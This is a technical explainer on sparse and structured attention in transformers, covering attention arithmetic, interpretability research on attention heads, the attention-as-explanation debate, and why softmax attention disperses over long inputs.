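# Sparse and structured attention in transformers: interpretability, generalisation and why the constraints are hard to impose

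## Attention matrices, sparsity and the meaning of a combinatorial constraint

A transformer is a neural network that processes each item in a sequence using information from the others. ChatGPT, Claude and most other current language models are transformers. The items, called tokens, are words or pieces of words in a language model, patches in an image model, and objects in a model of a physical scene. The network represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers. It revises these vectors over many steps, then computes a prediction from them, such as the next word of a text.

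Attention is the part of the network that moves information from one token to another. For each input, it produces tables of weights called attention matrices, in which the entry in row i and column j determines how much information token i receives from token j. In a standard transformer, every permitted entry is positive, so each token receives some information from every token it can attend to. Sparse attention sets most entries to exactly zero. Structured attention also requires the remaining entries to form a pattern, such as a tree. Much of the research on both is meant to reduce computation, but some is meant to produce models that people can understand and that still work on inputs unlike the training data.

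### From scores to weights

The transformer and its attention formula come from Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. The model multiplies each token's vector by three matrices, which it learned in training, and so obtains three shorter vectors: a query, a key and a value. The query of token i and the key of token j together determine how much i takes from j. The value of token j is what i takes. For an input of n tokens:

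score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

weight(i, j) = exp(score(i, j)) / [exp(score(i, 1)) + … + exp(score(i, n))]

output(i) = weight(i, 1) v₁ + … + weight(i, n) vₙ

The dot in the first line is the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and d is the number of entries in each query and key vector. The second line is the softmax function, which turns a row of scores into positive weights that sum to one. With all queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the three lines become softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V.

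Dividing by √d keeps the scores in a usable range. If the numbers in a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, so scores tend to grow in magnitude as d increases. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where its gradients (slopes) almost vanish. Training uses gradients to adjust the model, so the model barely learns when they are close to zero.

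A language model that learns to predict the next token must not see that token in advance. A causal mask therefore sets every score for a later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Because the exponential of minus infinity is zero, the attention matrix becomes lower-triangular, with one non-zero entry in row 1, two in row 2, and so on. "Causal" here refers only to the order of the tokens, not to cause and effect. Every such model has these zeros, whatever the input, so "sparse attention" refers to zeros beyond them.

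This example uses the row for "down" in the four-token sequence "the cat sat down", where "down" can attend to all four tokens. The query of "down" is (2, 0, 1, 1), so d is 4 and √d is 2. The values have two numbers each to keep the sums short.

| Token | Key | q · k | Score | exp(score) | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.087 | (0, 1) | (0, 0.087) |
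| cat | (1, 0, 1, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.644 | (2, 0) | (1.288, 0) |
| sat | (1, 3, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.237 | (0, 2) | (0, 0.474) |
| down | (−2, 0, 1, 1) | −2 | −1 | 0.368 | 0.032 | (1, 1) | (0.032, 0.032) |
| Sum | | | | 11.475 | 1.000 | | (1.320, 0.593) |

The output for "down" is (1.320, 0.593). Most of it comes from "cat", but every token has contributed something.

### Heads, layers and paths

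One such computation is called an attention head. A layer runs several heads side by side, each with its own learned matrices and therefore its own attention matrix. The original transformer used token vectors of 512 numbers and eight heads per layer, with queries, keys and values of 64 numbers each.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, rewrote this arrangement in a form that is easier to analyse. Each head multiplies its output by one more learned matrix and adds the result to the token's running vector, the residual stream. The heads of a layer work independently and their contributions simply add up. After the attention heads comes a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that transforms each token's vector separately and also adds its result to the stream. If h stands for the residual stream, a layer therefore computes

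h′ = h + Attention(h), and then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′).

Attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. The attention matrix determines which tokens a head moves information from, but what information it moves depends on the value and output matrices. An attention matrix therefore only partly describes what a head does.

Drawing the matrix as a graph often helps, with tokens as points and an arrow, or edge, from j to i wherever entry (i, j) is not zero. *From Self-Attention to Connection Laplacian* (2026) describes full attention as a graph with every possible edge, and sparse attention as a pruned version of it. Edges in successive layers join into paths. "The" can influence "down" through an edge to "cat" in one layer and an edge from "cat" to "down" in the next, even if no layer has a direct edge between them. A zero in one attention matrix therefore removes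 one direct edge but may leave other paths open. For this reason, Lei, Schölkopf and Posner (2024) count paths through all the layers of *SPARTAN*, a transformer that predicts how objects in a scene will move, before concluding that one object has no influence on another.

### What counts as sparse

The support of a row is the set of its non-zero entries. Softmax cannot shrink the support, because an exponential is always positive. As *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) notes, every word in the context ends up with some weight. (With more tokens to share it, the weight also tends to spread out, an effect that researchers call dispersion.)

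Trained models can nonetheless look sparse. *On the Expressive Power of Self-Attention Matrices* (2021) shows matrices from DistilBERT, a small language model, in which most entries are close to zero and the pattern changes with the input. But a weight close to zero can still affect the output. In the example above, "the" has a weight of only 0.087. If its value were (0, 20) instead of (0, 1), it would add 1.74 to the output, more than "cat" does. Because small weights let information through, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) designed their method in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* so that it could remove an edge altogether.

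If the row for "down" keeps only "cat" and "sat" and rescales their weights to sum to one, the weights become 0.731 and 0.269 and the output becomes (1.462, 0.538). No change to the value of "the", however large, can then alter the output, which softmax does not guarantee.

"Sparse" can also describe a model's weights or its activations. Weights, or parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. They stay fixed afterwards, whereas the model computes its attention matrices afresh for each input. Activations are the values that the network's internal units take on a given input. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which as few as about 1 in 1,000 weights were non-zero, and they also limited activations to about 1 in 4 non-zero. Neither restriction makes attention sparse. One of their models has a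 head with queries near zero and keys that hardly vary, so its softmax spreads attention almost evenly over the whole context and the attention matrix is about as dense as it could be.

### Rules about which edges may occur together

A combinatorial constraint is a rule about which sets of edges the model may use, so it can restrict which edges are present as well as how many. *Discrete Latent Structure in Neural Networks* (2023) gives a general notation in which each possible edge is marked 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the constraint is the set of permitted patterns of ones and zeros. Without a causal mask, four tokens have 16 possible edges, including those from a token to itself, and so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 patterns. Four common constraints reduce this number by very different amounts.

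| Constraint | Rule | Permitted patterns for four tokens |
|---|---|---|
| At most k entries per row (here k = 2) | Each token takes from no more than two tokens | 14,641 |
| One-to-one matching | Each token takes from exactly one token and gives to exactly one | 24 |
| Tree | One token is the root; every other token takes from one parent, with no loops | 64 |
| Causal graph | Edges join different tokens and never form a loop | 543 |

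The limit of k entries is the mildest constraint, because the model can apply it to each row separately. A matching ties the rows together, because once one token attends to "cat", no other token can. This suits problems like sorting numbers or solving a jigsaw, two of the tasks in *Learning Latent Permutations with Gumbel-Sinkhorn Networks* (2018), where each item goes in its own position. It makes little sense under a causal mask, because the first token could attend only to itself, which would leave the second token only itself, and so on until every token attends only to itself.

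In a grammatical dependency tree, every word except the root attaches to one other word. In "the cat sat down", "the" attaches to "cat", while "cat" and "down" attach to "sat", the root. Checking whether a set of edges forms a tree requires looking at all of them together, because a loop can run through any number of rows of the attention matrix.

In a causal graph, an edge from A to B means that A is a cause of B. Lei and colleagues use a local version, which includes only the influences active at a given moment. Two billiard balls on opposite sides of a table have no edge between them, but they gain one just before they collide. The constraint on the matrix requires only that the edges form no loops, which can be checked by inspecting the matrix. A matrix can therefore satisfy the constraint even if none of its edges match real causes.

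The number of patterns grows very fast with the number of tokens. There are n! matchings of n tokens, which is 24 for four tokens and more than three million for ten. Such constraints are also hard to learn because an edge is either present or absent, while standard training proceeds by small adjustments.

### Reading a model

In the sense that matters for sparse attention, interpretability means finding out which components of a model produce a given behaviour, and how. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this mechanistic interpretability in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*. The result is usually a circuit, which is a small set of components, such as attention heads and MLPs, and the connections through which they jointly produce the behaviour.

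Researchers also look for features, which are directions in the space of a model's activations that represent a recognisable property of the input, such as a word being a colour. Barez and colleagues define features to include shapes other than straight directions, but require that changing a feature changes the behaviour associated with the property.

Features are often hard to find because they don't each have a unit of their own. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in tiny networks that had to store five features in two dimensions. When all the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them in opposite pairs, and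 at 90% it stored all five in a pentagon, with some interference between them. The paper calls such rarely present features "sparse", which is a different sense of the word from sparsity in attention. In large language models, superposition remains a hypothesis. If it occurs there, it limits how much sparse attention can help a reader interpret the model, because removing edges reduces the number of routes between tokens, but each remaining route can still carry many features at once.

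### Inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution input differs in some specified way from the model's training data. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of more than 400 papers on language processing, defines this in terms of probability distributions. Training and test data each have a distribution over inputs and correct answers, and the test is out of distribution if the two distributions differ. In the most common case, covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the correct answer to any given input stays the same. A model that learned to add two-digit numbers and now has to add five-digit ones faces a covariate shift in length. If it still adds correctly, it shows length generalisation.

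The definition makes generalisation relative to a named property of the data. A model may handle longer inputs but fail on a new topic, so it is incomplete to say only that it "generalises out of distribution". Hupkes and colleagues found many studies that assumed a shift without checking for it, sometimes because the training data was not public. The problem is worse for language because, as *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) observes, it is hard to define a natural distribution of language, and so hard to say what falls outside it.

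### The hypothesis

Much of this work is motivated by the hope that a model which passes information only where it is needed should be easier to interpret and less easily misled by irrelevant input. The hope for interpretability goes back to the original transformer paper, which suggested as a side benefit that attention "could yield more interpretable models".

Draye and colleagues give a small example of what a more readable model might look like. They trained two four-layer transformers, with one head per layer, to add two-digit numbers. Both got the example sums right. The standard model spread information about each digit across all the positions. The other model was trained with a penalty on edges. In its first layer it looked up the digits to be added, and in its second it looked up the carry only when there was one. This is a toy problem with 13 possible tokens, and a person already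 knows the right algorithm, which makes it much easier to recognise.

If no path leads from an irrelevant object to a prediction, removing the object cannot change the prediction. Lei and colleagues make this argument for robustness about objects in a scene, and it holds provided the model has kept the right edges. Sparsity alone does not ensure this, because a model may drop a useful connection and keep a misleading one that happened to predict well during training.

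One experiment does link interpretability to performance on unfamiliar inputs, though it used sparse weights rather than sparse attention. Gao and colleagues traced how their model decides whether to close a nested list in Python code. The head described above, which spreads its attention evenly, averages a signal for opening brackets over the whole context, so the signal should weaken as the list gets longer. From this they predicted that the model would fail on long lists, and it did. Dense models of similar ability could be made to fail in the same way. A model can therefore become easier to interpret without becoming more robust, so the two halves of the hypothesis need separate tests. One should measure whether people can find smaller and clearer circuits at equal performance, and the other whether accuracy falls less under a specified change in the data.

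## Why attention patterns do not explain what a model computes

Experiments and proofs since 2019 have given several separate reasons to doubt that a word with most of the attention weight explains the model's output. In the years after attention came into use, many papers on language processing assumed that it did, often with a heatmap that shaded each word by its weight. Sparse attention would help with some of these problems. Others concern what a head does with the tokens it attends to, and they remain however sparse the attention is.

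### Different weights can give the same output

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) systematically tested the practice of using attention weights to explain a model's predictions. Most of their models were BiLSTMs, not transformers. A BiLSTM processes a text one word at a time in both directions and produces a vector for each word that can carry information about all the other words. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors, and the network predicts from this average. The tasks included judging film reviews, recognising diabetes in hospital discharge notes and answering questions about news stories.

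If attention weights explain a prediction, the words with the highest weights should also be the most important by other measures. Jain and Wallace tested this with the gradient, which measures how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's input, and leave-one-out, which measures how much the output changes when the word is removed. They compared each measure's ranking of the words with attention's, using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between attention and gradients was about 0.37 on long film reviews, about 0.1 on newsgroup posts, and below 0.5 on every dataset. It was about 0.65 on the same film reviews in a simpler network that computed each word's vector without mixing in other words. Jain and Wallace suspected that mixing lowered the correlation, because a weight on the vector for "waste" also applies to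 the information from other words in that vector.

If attention weights explain a prediction, changing them should change the prediction. Jain and Wallace randomly shuffled the weights for each text 100 times, and in many cases the prediction hardly changed, even when one word had held a large weight. They then searched for the weights that differed most from the originals while keeping the prediction within a small tolerance (0.01 for classification). In one negative film review, the model attended most to "waste", but the search found weights concentrated on "was" that gave the same prediction. For many texts, the new weights were almost as different from the old ones as two distributions can be. Predictions for patients with diabetes were the main exception. A few telling words probably drove those predictions, and moving attention away from them changed the result.

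In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accepted the correlations but rejected the conclusion that Jain and Wallace drew from their search for alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the network that computes them and searched separately for each text. They had not shown that any trained model would produce such weights across a whole dataset. An average film review has 179 tokens and the prediction is a single number, so it is unsurprising that other weights give the same prediction.

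Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests. The simplest replaces attention with equal weights. On two news datasets this lowered the F1 score, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, by less than 0.01, so the learned weights could explain almost none of the model's performance there. They also trained the same model from eight random starting points to measure how much its weights normally vary. The weights varied little for short review sentences but a good deal for patients without diabetes. Next, they trained a complete adversarial model to match the original's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. On all four remaining datasets, the adversarial model maintained the F1 score while its weights differed from the original's by more than 0.4 on average, on a scale that ends near 0.69.

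Wiegreffe and Pinter's last test checked whether attention weights are useful outside the model that produced them. They gave the weights to a simple network that processes each word in isolation and recorded its F1 score.

| Source of the attention weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short review sentences | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
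| Original BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights beat equal weights on every dataset and the adversary's weights on three out of four, so they contain information about which words matter. But the adversary's existence means a model could have reached the same predictions with quite different attention. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention explains a prediction depends on the kind of explanation one wants. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one matches what the model did. Their results leave some support for attention as a plausible explanation but give reason to doubt it as a faithful one.

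This debate mostly concerned BiLSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism, as *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) pointed out. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved a related result for transformers in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They showed that attention weights are not identifiable on long inputs, meaning that the head's output does not uniquely determine them.

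Let A be a head's attention matrix for n tokens, and let T be a table whose row j contains what token j would contribute at full weight. The head's output is the product AT. Each row of T is computed from a value vector with d_v numbers, so at most d_v rows can be linearly independent. If n is larger than d_v, some rows are linear combinations of others, and some changes to a row of A leave AT unchanged. These changes form a space of at least n − d_v dimensions. The weights must still sum to one, which removes at most one dimension and leaves at least n − d_v − 1. Softmax weights are all strictly positive, so a small enough change in any of the remaining directions keeps them positive and gives the same output.

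The sentence "the cat sat down" has four tokens, and each value in the earlier example has two numbers, so the attention weights can change in 4 − 2 − 1 = 1 direction without changing the output. The values of "cat" and "sat", (2, 0) and (0, 2), add up to twice the value of "down", (1, 1), so moving equal amounts of weight from "cat" and "sat" to "down" leaves the output the same.

| Weights | the | cat | sat | down | Output |
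|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.087 | 0.644 | 0.237 | 0.032 | (1.320, 0.593) |
| Alternative | 0.087 | 0.414 | 0.007 | 0.492 | (1.320, 0.593) |

"Down" now has the highest weight instead of the lowest, and the weight on "sat" is close to zero. In BERT, the language model that Brunner and colleagues studied, each value vector has 64 numbers, so an input of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 such directions in every head.

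Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the attention weights that cancels out and studying the rest, which they named effective attention. It was identical to ordinary attention below 64 tokens, and the two differed more as inputs grew longer. In BERT's middle layers, ordinary attention peaks on a marker that separates sentences, but effective attention does not, so the weight in that peak had no effect on the output. Effective attention can be negative, however, which makes it hard to interpret as a share. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a different correction that keeps the weights a probability distribution. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) changes the architecture instead. Short queries and keys cannot produce every possible table of scores, so shrinking them may rule out some of the other weights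 that would give the same output. Longer value vectors raise the input length up to which the weights are unique.

The proof implies that sparse attention leaves less room for alternative weights, because weights cannot fall below zero. If a row attends to only one token, other weights can give the same output only if the values of other tokens happen to average to that token's value. Jain and Wallace had already named hard, sparse attention as a promising remedy, arguing that a model that selects only a few inputs can use nothing else. But the selected inputs are vectors that may already contain information from elsewhere in the text.

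Researchers have since moved from observing attention to changing it, a shift that Kadem and Zheng (2026) trace in a review of work on attention heads. Researchers who suspect that a head matters now alter or remove it and measure the effect on the output, which tests the causal claim directly. The 2019 experiments also intervened, but on the weights of a single layer in a small classifier. Current work mostly intervenes on particular heads and on the features that produce their scores.

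### One matrix in isolation can mislead

Even a correct account of one attention matrix may reveal little about the model as a whole. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Li and colleagues showed this with small transformers trained on Dyck languages, which consist of correctly nested brackets of several types, with a limit on nesting depth. After "( [ ]" the only closing bracket allowed is ")". The textbook algorithm keeps a stack of unclosed brackets and checks the top one, so one might expect a head to attend to the most recent unclosed bracket.

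Wen and colleagues characterised the solutions from the fact that inserting a matched pair such as "[ ]" into a string does not change which closing bracket may come next. In a model that always predicts correctly, the contributions of the two brackets must therefore cancel. Their first theorem states this balance condition for a two-layer transformer. The condition applies to attention weights and values together, so many attention patterns can satisfy it if the values compensate.

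One of these patterns is uniform. Suppose that the first layer has given each bracket a vector for its type and depth, and that each closing bracket's value vector is the negative of its partner's. If a head then attends equally to all earlier brackets, the matched pairs cancel. Its output represents only the unclosed brackets and their depths, up to an overall scale, and the MLP can find the deepest. The head's attention matrix contains no information about the brackets. Wen and colleagues trained transformers with attention fixed to be uniform, and accuracy was above 99%.

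Ordinary training did not produce one consistent pattern either. When models were trained from different random starting points, the distance between their attention matrices averaged 2.20 in one setting and 2.27 in another, compared with 2.85 for matrices filled at random. A reader who found a stack-like pattern in one of these models would learn about that model but very little about how transformers in general solve the task. Reading weights instead of attention does not avoid the problem, because another theorem in the paper shows that inspecting a single weight matrix is not enough to distinguish between models that compute different functions.

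When Wen and colleagues added a training penalty for violating the balance condition, the models generalised better to strings longer than those in the training data. The condition involves attention and values together, while the attention pattern alone was nearly arbitrary. These are tiny models trained on an artificial language, and real text has no comparable rule to check against. The result still matters for the hope behind sparse attention, because a model with a fully dense pattern works here. Limiting each row to a few edges would exclude that solution and push the model towards something closer to the textbook algorithm.

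### Query-key and output-value circuits

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues divided each head into two parts that researchers can study separately. If hᵢ is the residual stream of token i and W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are the head's query, key, value and output matrices, then

score(i, j) = hᵢᵀ W_QK hⱼ / √d, where W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K

contribution of j to i = weight(i, j) · W_OV hⱼ, where W_OV = W_O W_V.

A head's query-key circuit (the matrix W_QK) determines where it attends, and its output-value circuit (the matrix W_OV) determines what information it moves from those positions. An attention matrix records only the result of the query-key circuit on one input, not why the circuit produced that result.

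The word labels on an attention heatmap can also mislead, because beyond the first layer a head attends to vectors that already combine several words. Brunner and colleagues used gradients to estimate how much each word contributed to these vectors in BERT. The share from a vector's own word fell steadily with depth, although it usually remained the largest.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, explain a score by breaking it into features. They first train a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites each residual-stream vector as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary, plus an error. If feature f has direction v_f and strength a_f(i) on token i, the score becomes

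score(i, j) = Σ_f Σ_g a_f(i) · a_g(j) · (v_fᵀ W_QK v_g) / √d + bias and error terms.

Each term in the double sum belongs to one pair of features, with f on the query token and g on the key token. Sorting the terms by size shows which pairs contribute most to the score. Kamath and colleagues also calculate each head's contribution to the link between a feature on one token and a feature on another, by multiplying the head's attention weight by the effect of its output-value circuit.

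Kamath and colleagues applied this to Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's language model. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". The attention matrices show that the last "Aunt" attends to "Sally", which was easy to guess. The features show that it does so because earlier heads had copied information from the first "Aunt" to "Sally". This gave "Sally" a feature for the name of an aunt or uncle, which later heads matched. When they suppressed this feature in the query-key circuits of the relevant heads, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of all heads, possibly because later heads take over when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

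An attention matrix does not show why a head attends to a token or what the head writes. Kamath and colleagues studied a model that answered yes to "The color of a banana is yellow?" and no when "yellow" was replaced with "red". In both cases information moves from "banana" to the colour word, but through different heads. One group attends to "banana" when the colour fits and writes a feature for plausible properties. Another attends to it when the colour does not fit and writes a feature for discordant statements. When they replaced a "yellow" feature with a "red" one on the query side of these heads, the answer changed from yes to no. They found no clear sign that the model first works out the colour of a banana and then compares it with the colour in the question. The same heads seemed to check sums such as 18 + 5 = 23.

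The method explains one attention score at a time, but a full explanation of an attention weight must also cover the other scores in the row, because the weight depends on them too. Kamath and colleagues can inspect those scores one by one but cannot automatically identify the ones that matter. Large error terms also hid some of the steps. In the multiple-choice question they studied, they could show that heads attend to the option with a "correct answer" feature, but not how the model computed that feature.

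In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) split the joint space of queries and keys into low-dimensional parts that a person can interpret. Attention scores are high when features of a query and a key align within one of these parts.

Reading the feature pairs directly from the weights, once for all inputs, would be more convenient but is risky, as Transformer Circuits Thread's *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* shows. The study expands a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million direct weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. For the token "IN", the largest direct weight to an output makes "utions" more likely, although "utions" never follows "IN" in the training data. Such weights are a side effect of squeezing many connections through a small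 residual stream. Removing the 70% of weights with the least effect on the model's predictions increased its loss by only 0.01 nats (the unit of prediction error), but a weight's size did not reliably indicate whether it was useful.

### Heads with several jobs, and jobs with several heads

All of this assumes that a head is a sensible unit to explain. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines that assumption with a tool that shows how a head behaves across a large body of text instead of on a few chosen prompts. It studies four heads from Claude 3.5 Haiku, which range from fairly clear to mostly obscure.

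The clearest example is an induction head that also matches by sound. A basic induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies it, which lets a model continue a repeated phrase. In a poem, this head attends from "gleam" to the line break after "dream" because a feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line matches a feature for a line break after an "ee" sound. The output-value circuit then copies the line break, as in ordinary induction.

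Earlier research on how the model tracks line width had found another head, which attends from one line break to the previous one. On a wider range of text, this head also joins the parts of long words, attending from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability", and the parts of years, attending from "776" to "1" in "1776". When Luger and colleagues projected the head's queries, keys and outputs onto the few directions in which they vary most, the three behaviours formed separate clusters. Their description was still incomplete, because when they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. Neither the attention patterns nor the features had revealed this limit.

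Luger and colleagues' best guess is that the head that picks answers to multiple-choice questions has one general job, which is to find content that the model has marked as relevant and is about to repeat. The head seemed at first to be similar to the previous case, because multiple-choice questions make up little of what it responds to. It also attends to the relevant part of the text in sentiment classification and two-speaker dialogue, but its projections formed one continuous cloud, and the features for relevant content in different contexts were close together in its key space. Luger and colleagues are not fully convinced by their interpretation, partly because they have no description precise enough to test.

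The fourth head mostly connects places and people, and tends to attend to the one that does not belong. Luger and colleagues wrote 185 sentences that listed five cities as belonging to one country, with one foreign city among them. In 98% of the sentences, the country attended more to the foreign city than to any of its own. In ordinary text the pattern is much harder to see. In one passage about Zambia, "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" attends strongly to an unrelated word, "a", and the two words alone do not show why. An earlier head had moved information about Zambia onto that "a". When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the weight on "a" fell from 0.87 to 0.08.

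Sparse attention would not by itself solve these problems. Each of the line-width head's three jobs can be seen in a single edge between two tokens, so deleting the other edges would leave all three jobs in the same head. In the Zambia passage, deleting weak edges would make the edge from "Ivory" to "a" stand out more, but it would look just as meaningless.

An attention head can combine several functions more easily than an MLP unit can. An MLP unit always writes along one direction in the residual stream, so if it represents several things, later layers need other units to tell them apart. A head can write along as many independent directions as its value vectors have dimensions, so it can keep its functions separate without relying on other heads. A head with several functions is therefore not necessarily an example of superposition.

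Attention superposition would mean that several heads share a behaviour that no single head shows clearly. *An OV-coherent toy model of attention head superposition* proposes one reason why training might produce it. What a head should copy from one token may depend on other tokens that it is not attending to. Its output-value circuit processes each token separately, so it cannot adjust for those other tokens. Several heads that attend to different tokens can make the adjustment together, because their outputs can reinforce or cancel one another.

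The evidence from larger models is indirect. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for an attention layer in an 18-layer transformer. Each of its features could use its own mixture of the original heads. When they restricted every feature to a single head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to be equally accurate, and the features more often linked tokens that had no apparent connection. This shows that single heads are a poor unit for many features. Jermyn and colleagues consider the results preliminary and moderate support for attention superposition. Luger and colleagues suspect that it occurs but know of no confirmed example in a real large language model.

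Better units may also be hard to interpret. If the answer-selection head has one job, that job involves many kinds of content and may take many dimensions to describe, and researchers have little experience interpreting anything like that. Existing methods for breaking up an attention layer mostly learn features that write along a single direction. They can separate the jobs of a mixed head, but they also split a general operation such as copying into many small pieces. Researchers can now inspect more heads, however. Neuronpedia's *HeadVis, plus NLA Contributions and more SAEs* announced access to more than 36,000 of them in 37 models.

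### Replacing heads with short programs

Many heads nonetheless have patterns that a few lines of code can reproduce. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) recorded attention matrices on short, simple stories and gave summaries of them to Claude Sonnet 4, a language model, which wrote Python functions that take a sentence and return an attention matrix. A typical function might send all attention to the first token, or link each word to another by a rule of grammar. The model then received one round of feedback on the best and worst results. The library contains 1,664 programs, one for each head in four models (144 each in BERT and GPT-2, 704 in TinyLlama and 672 in Llama-3B), and cost about $150 to produce.

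Hayes and colleagues scored each program by its overlap with the real attention matrix. They added up the smaller of the two weights at every entry and divided by the sum of the larger ones, so a perfect match scores 100%. Using the best program in the library for each head, the main text reports average scores of 69% for GPT-2, 74% for TinyLlama and 79% for Llama-3B, but an appendix gives 61% for GPT-2 and 67% for TinyLlama. Programs fitted BERT poorly, perhaps because its tokens can attend in both directions. For 95.8% of heads in GPT-2 and 99.9% in TinyLlama, a program written for another head fitted better than the one written for that head.

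A program that closely matches a head's attention could still miss the parts that affect the model's output. To test this, Hayes and colleagues ran the models with programs replacing the original attention, starting with the best-fitting heads. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Replacing a quarter of the heads (36 in GPT-2, 176 in TinyLlama and 168 in Llama-3B) increased perplexity by as little as 16% on average. Programs of the wrong type increased it by more than 1,000% after replacing the first 5–10% of heads. On six question-answering benchmarks, programs could replace 30–40% of heads without a significant loss in performance.

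Part of this success comes from heads that hardly matter. Many of the best-fitting programs attend mainly to the first token, a common pattern in heads that contribute little (researchers call such tokens attention sinks). Hayes and colleagues therefore compared replacing heads with deleting them. In GPT-2 and Llama-3B, programs gave better perplexity than deletion at every level tested. In TinyLlama, there was no difference until about a quarter of the heads had been replaced or deleted. On the question-answering benchmarks, deletion did about as well as programs until that share reached roughly half in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama, so for those two models the 30–40% figure is weak evidence of the programs' quality.

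The perplexity results, especially for Llama-3B, are stronger evidence against the view that attention patterns are too tangled to interpret. But a program replaces only a head's attention matrix. The original value and output matrices still determine what information the head moves. A substantial fraction of heads also have no program that matches even 60% of their attention.

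## How softmax attention loses focus as inputs grow

An attention head that picks out the right token in a short input can lose it in a long one. Because no softmax weight is zero, each extra token takes a little weight from the rest. A thousand irrelevant tokens, each with a weight of 0.0005, together take half of the total. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that this dispersion eventually affects every head that attends to the whole input as the input grows. Their theorem is a strong argument for attention with exact zeros, but other remedies keep softmax.

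### A limit on every weight

The proof begins with one row of scores. Let m be the lowest score, M the highest and δ = M − m the spread. Softmax can also have a temperature θ, a number that divides every score before the exponential. Standard attention uses θ = 1, and a lower temperature moves weight towards the highest scores. No token's exponential can exceed exp(M/θ). Softmax divides it by a sum of n exponentials, each of which is at least exp(m/θ). Therefore

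weight ≤ exp(M/θ) / [n · exp(m/θ)] = (1/n) · exp(δ/θ).

If the spread stays below a fixed value, every weight falls towards zero as n grows. In "the cat sat down", the scores ran from −1 to 2, so the spread was 3 and the upper bound on each weight is exp(3)/n, or about 20/n. For four tokens the bound is about 5, which is useless because weights never exceed 1. With the same spread and 2,000 tokens, no weight could exceed about 0.01.

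The rest of the proof shows that a transformer cannot keep widening the spread as the input grows. A language model has a finite vocabulary, so its initial token vectors lie within a bounded region. An MLP is a continuous function, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another one. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, which stays within the bounds of those vectors. Adding this output to the residual stream gives another bounded vector. After every layer, the vectors therefore lie in a region whose size depends on the model's parameters but not on the number of tokens. The queries, keys and scores are bounded in the same way. For any small number ε, all of a head's weights are below ε once n exceeds exp(δ/θ)/ε.

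Veličković and colleagues measured the spread in the heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. With these measurements, the bound gives very different limits.

| Spread in Gemma 2B | δ | Highest possible weight at 4,000 tokens | Tokens needed before the bound falls below 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 2.28 | 0.002 | 10 |
| Average | 5.69 | 0.07 | 296 |
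| Largest | 14.78 | no limit | 2.6 million |

The theorem holds in the limit, but the input length at which it starts to restrict a head's focus varies widely between heads. At the average spread, no token in the file can receive more than about 7% of the weight, while at the largest spread the bound has no real effect until the input reaches millions of tokens. Spreads vary even more in the larger Gemma 7B. The smallest is 0.09, which forces almost equal weights, and the largest is 32.74, at which the bound has no effect below about 160 trillion tokens. These figures come from a single file, and other text could widen the spread. But a weight only comes close to the bound if nearly all the other tokens have the lowest score, so real heads lose focus sooner than the table suggests.

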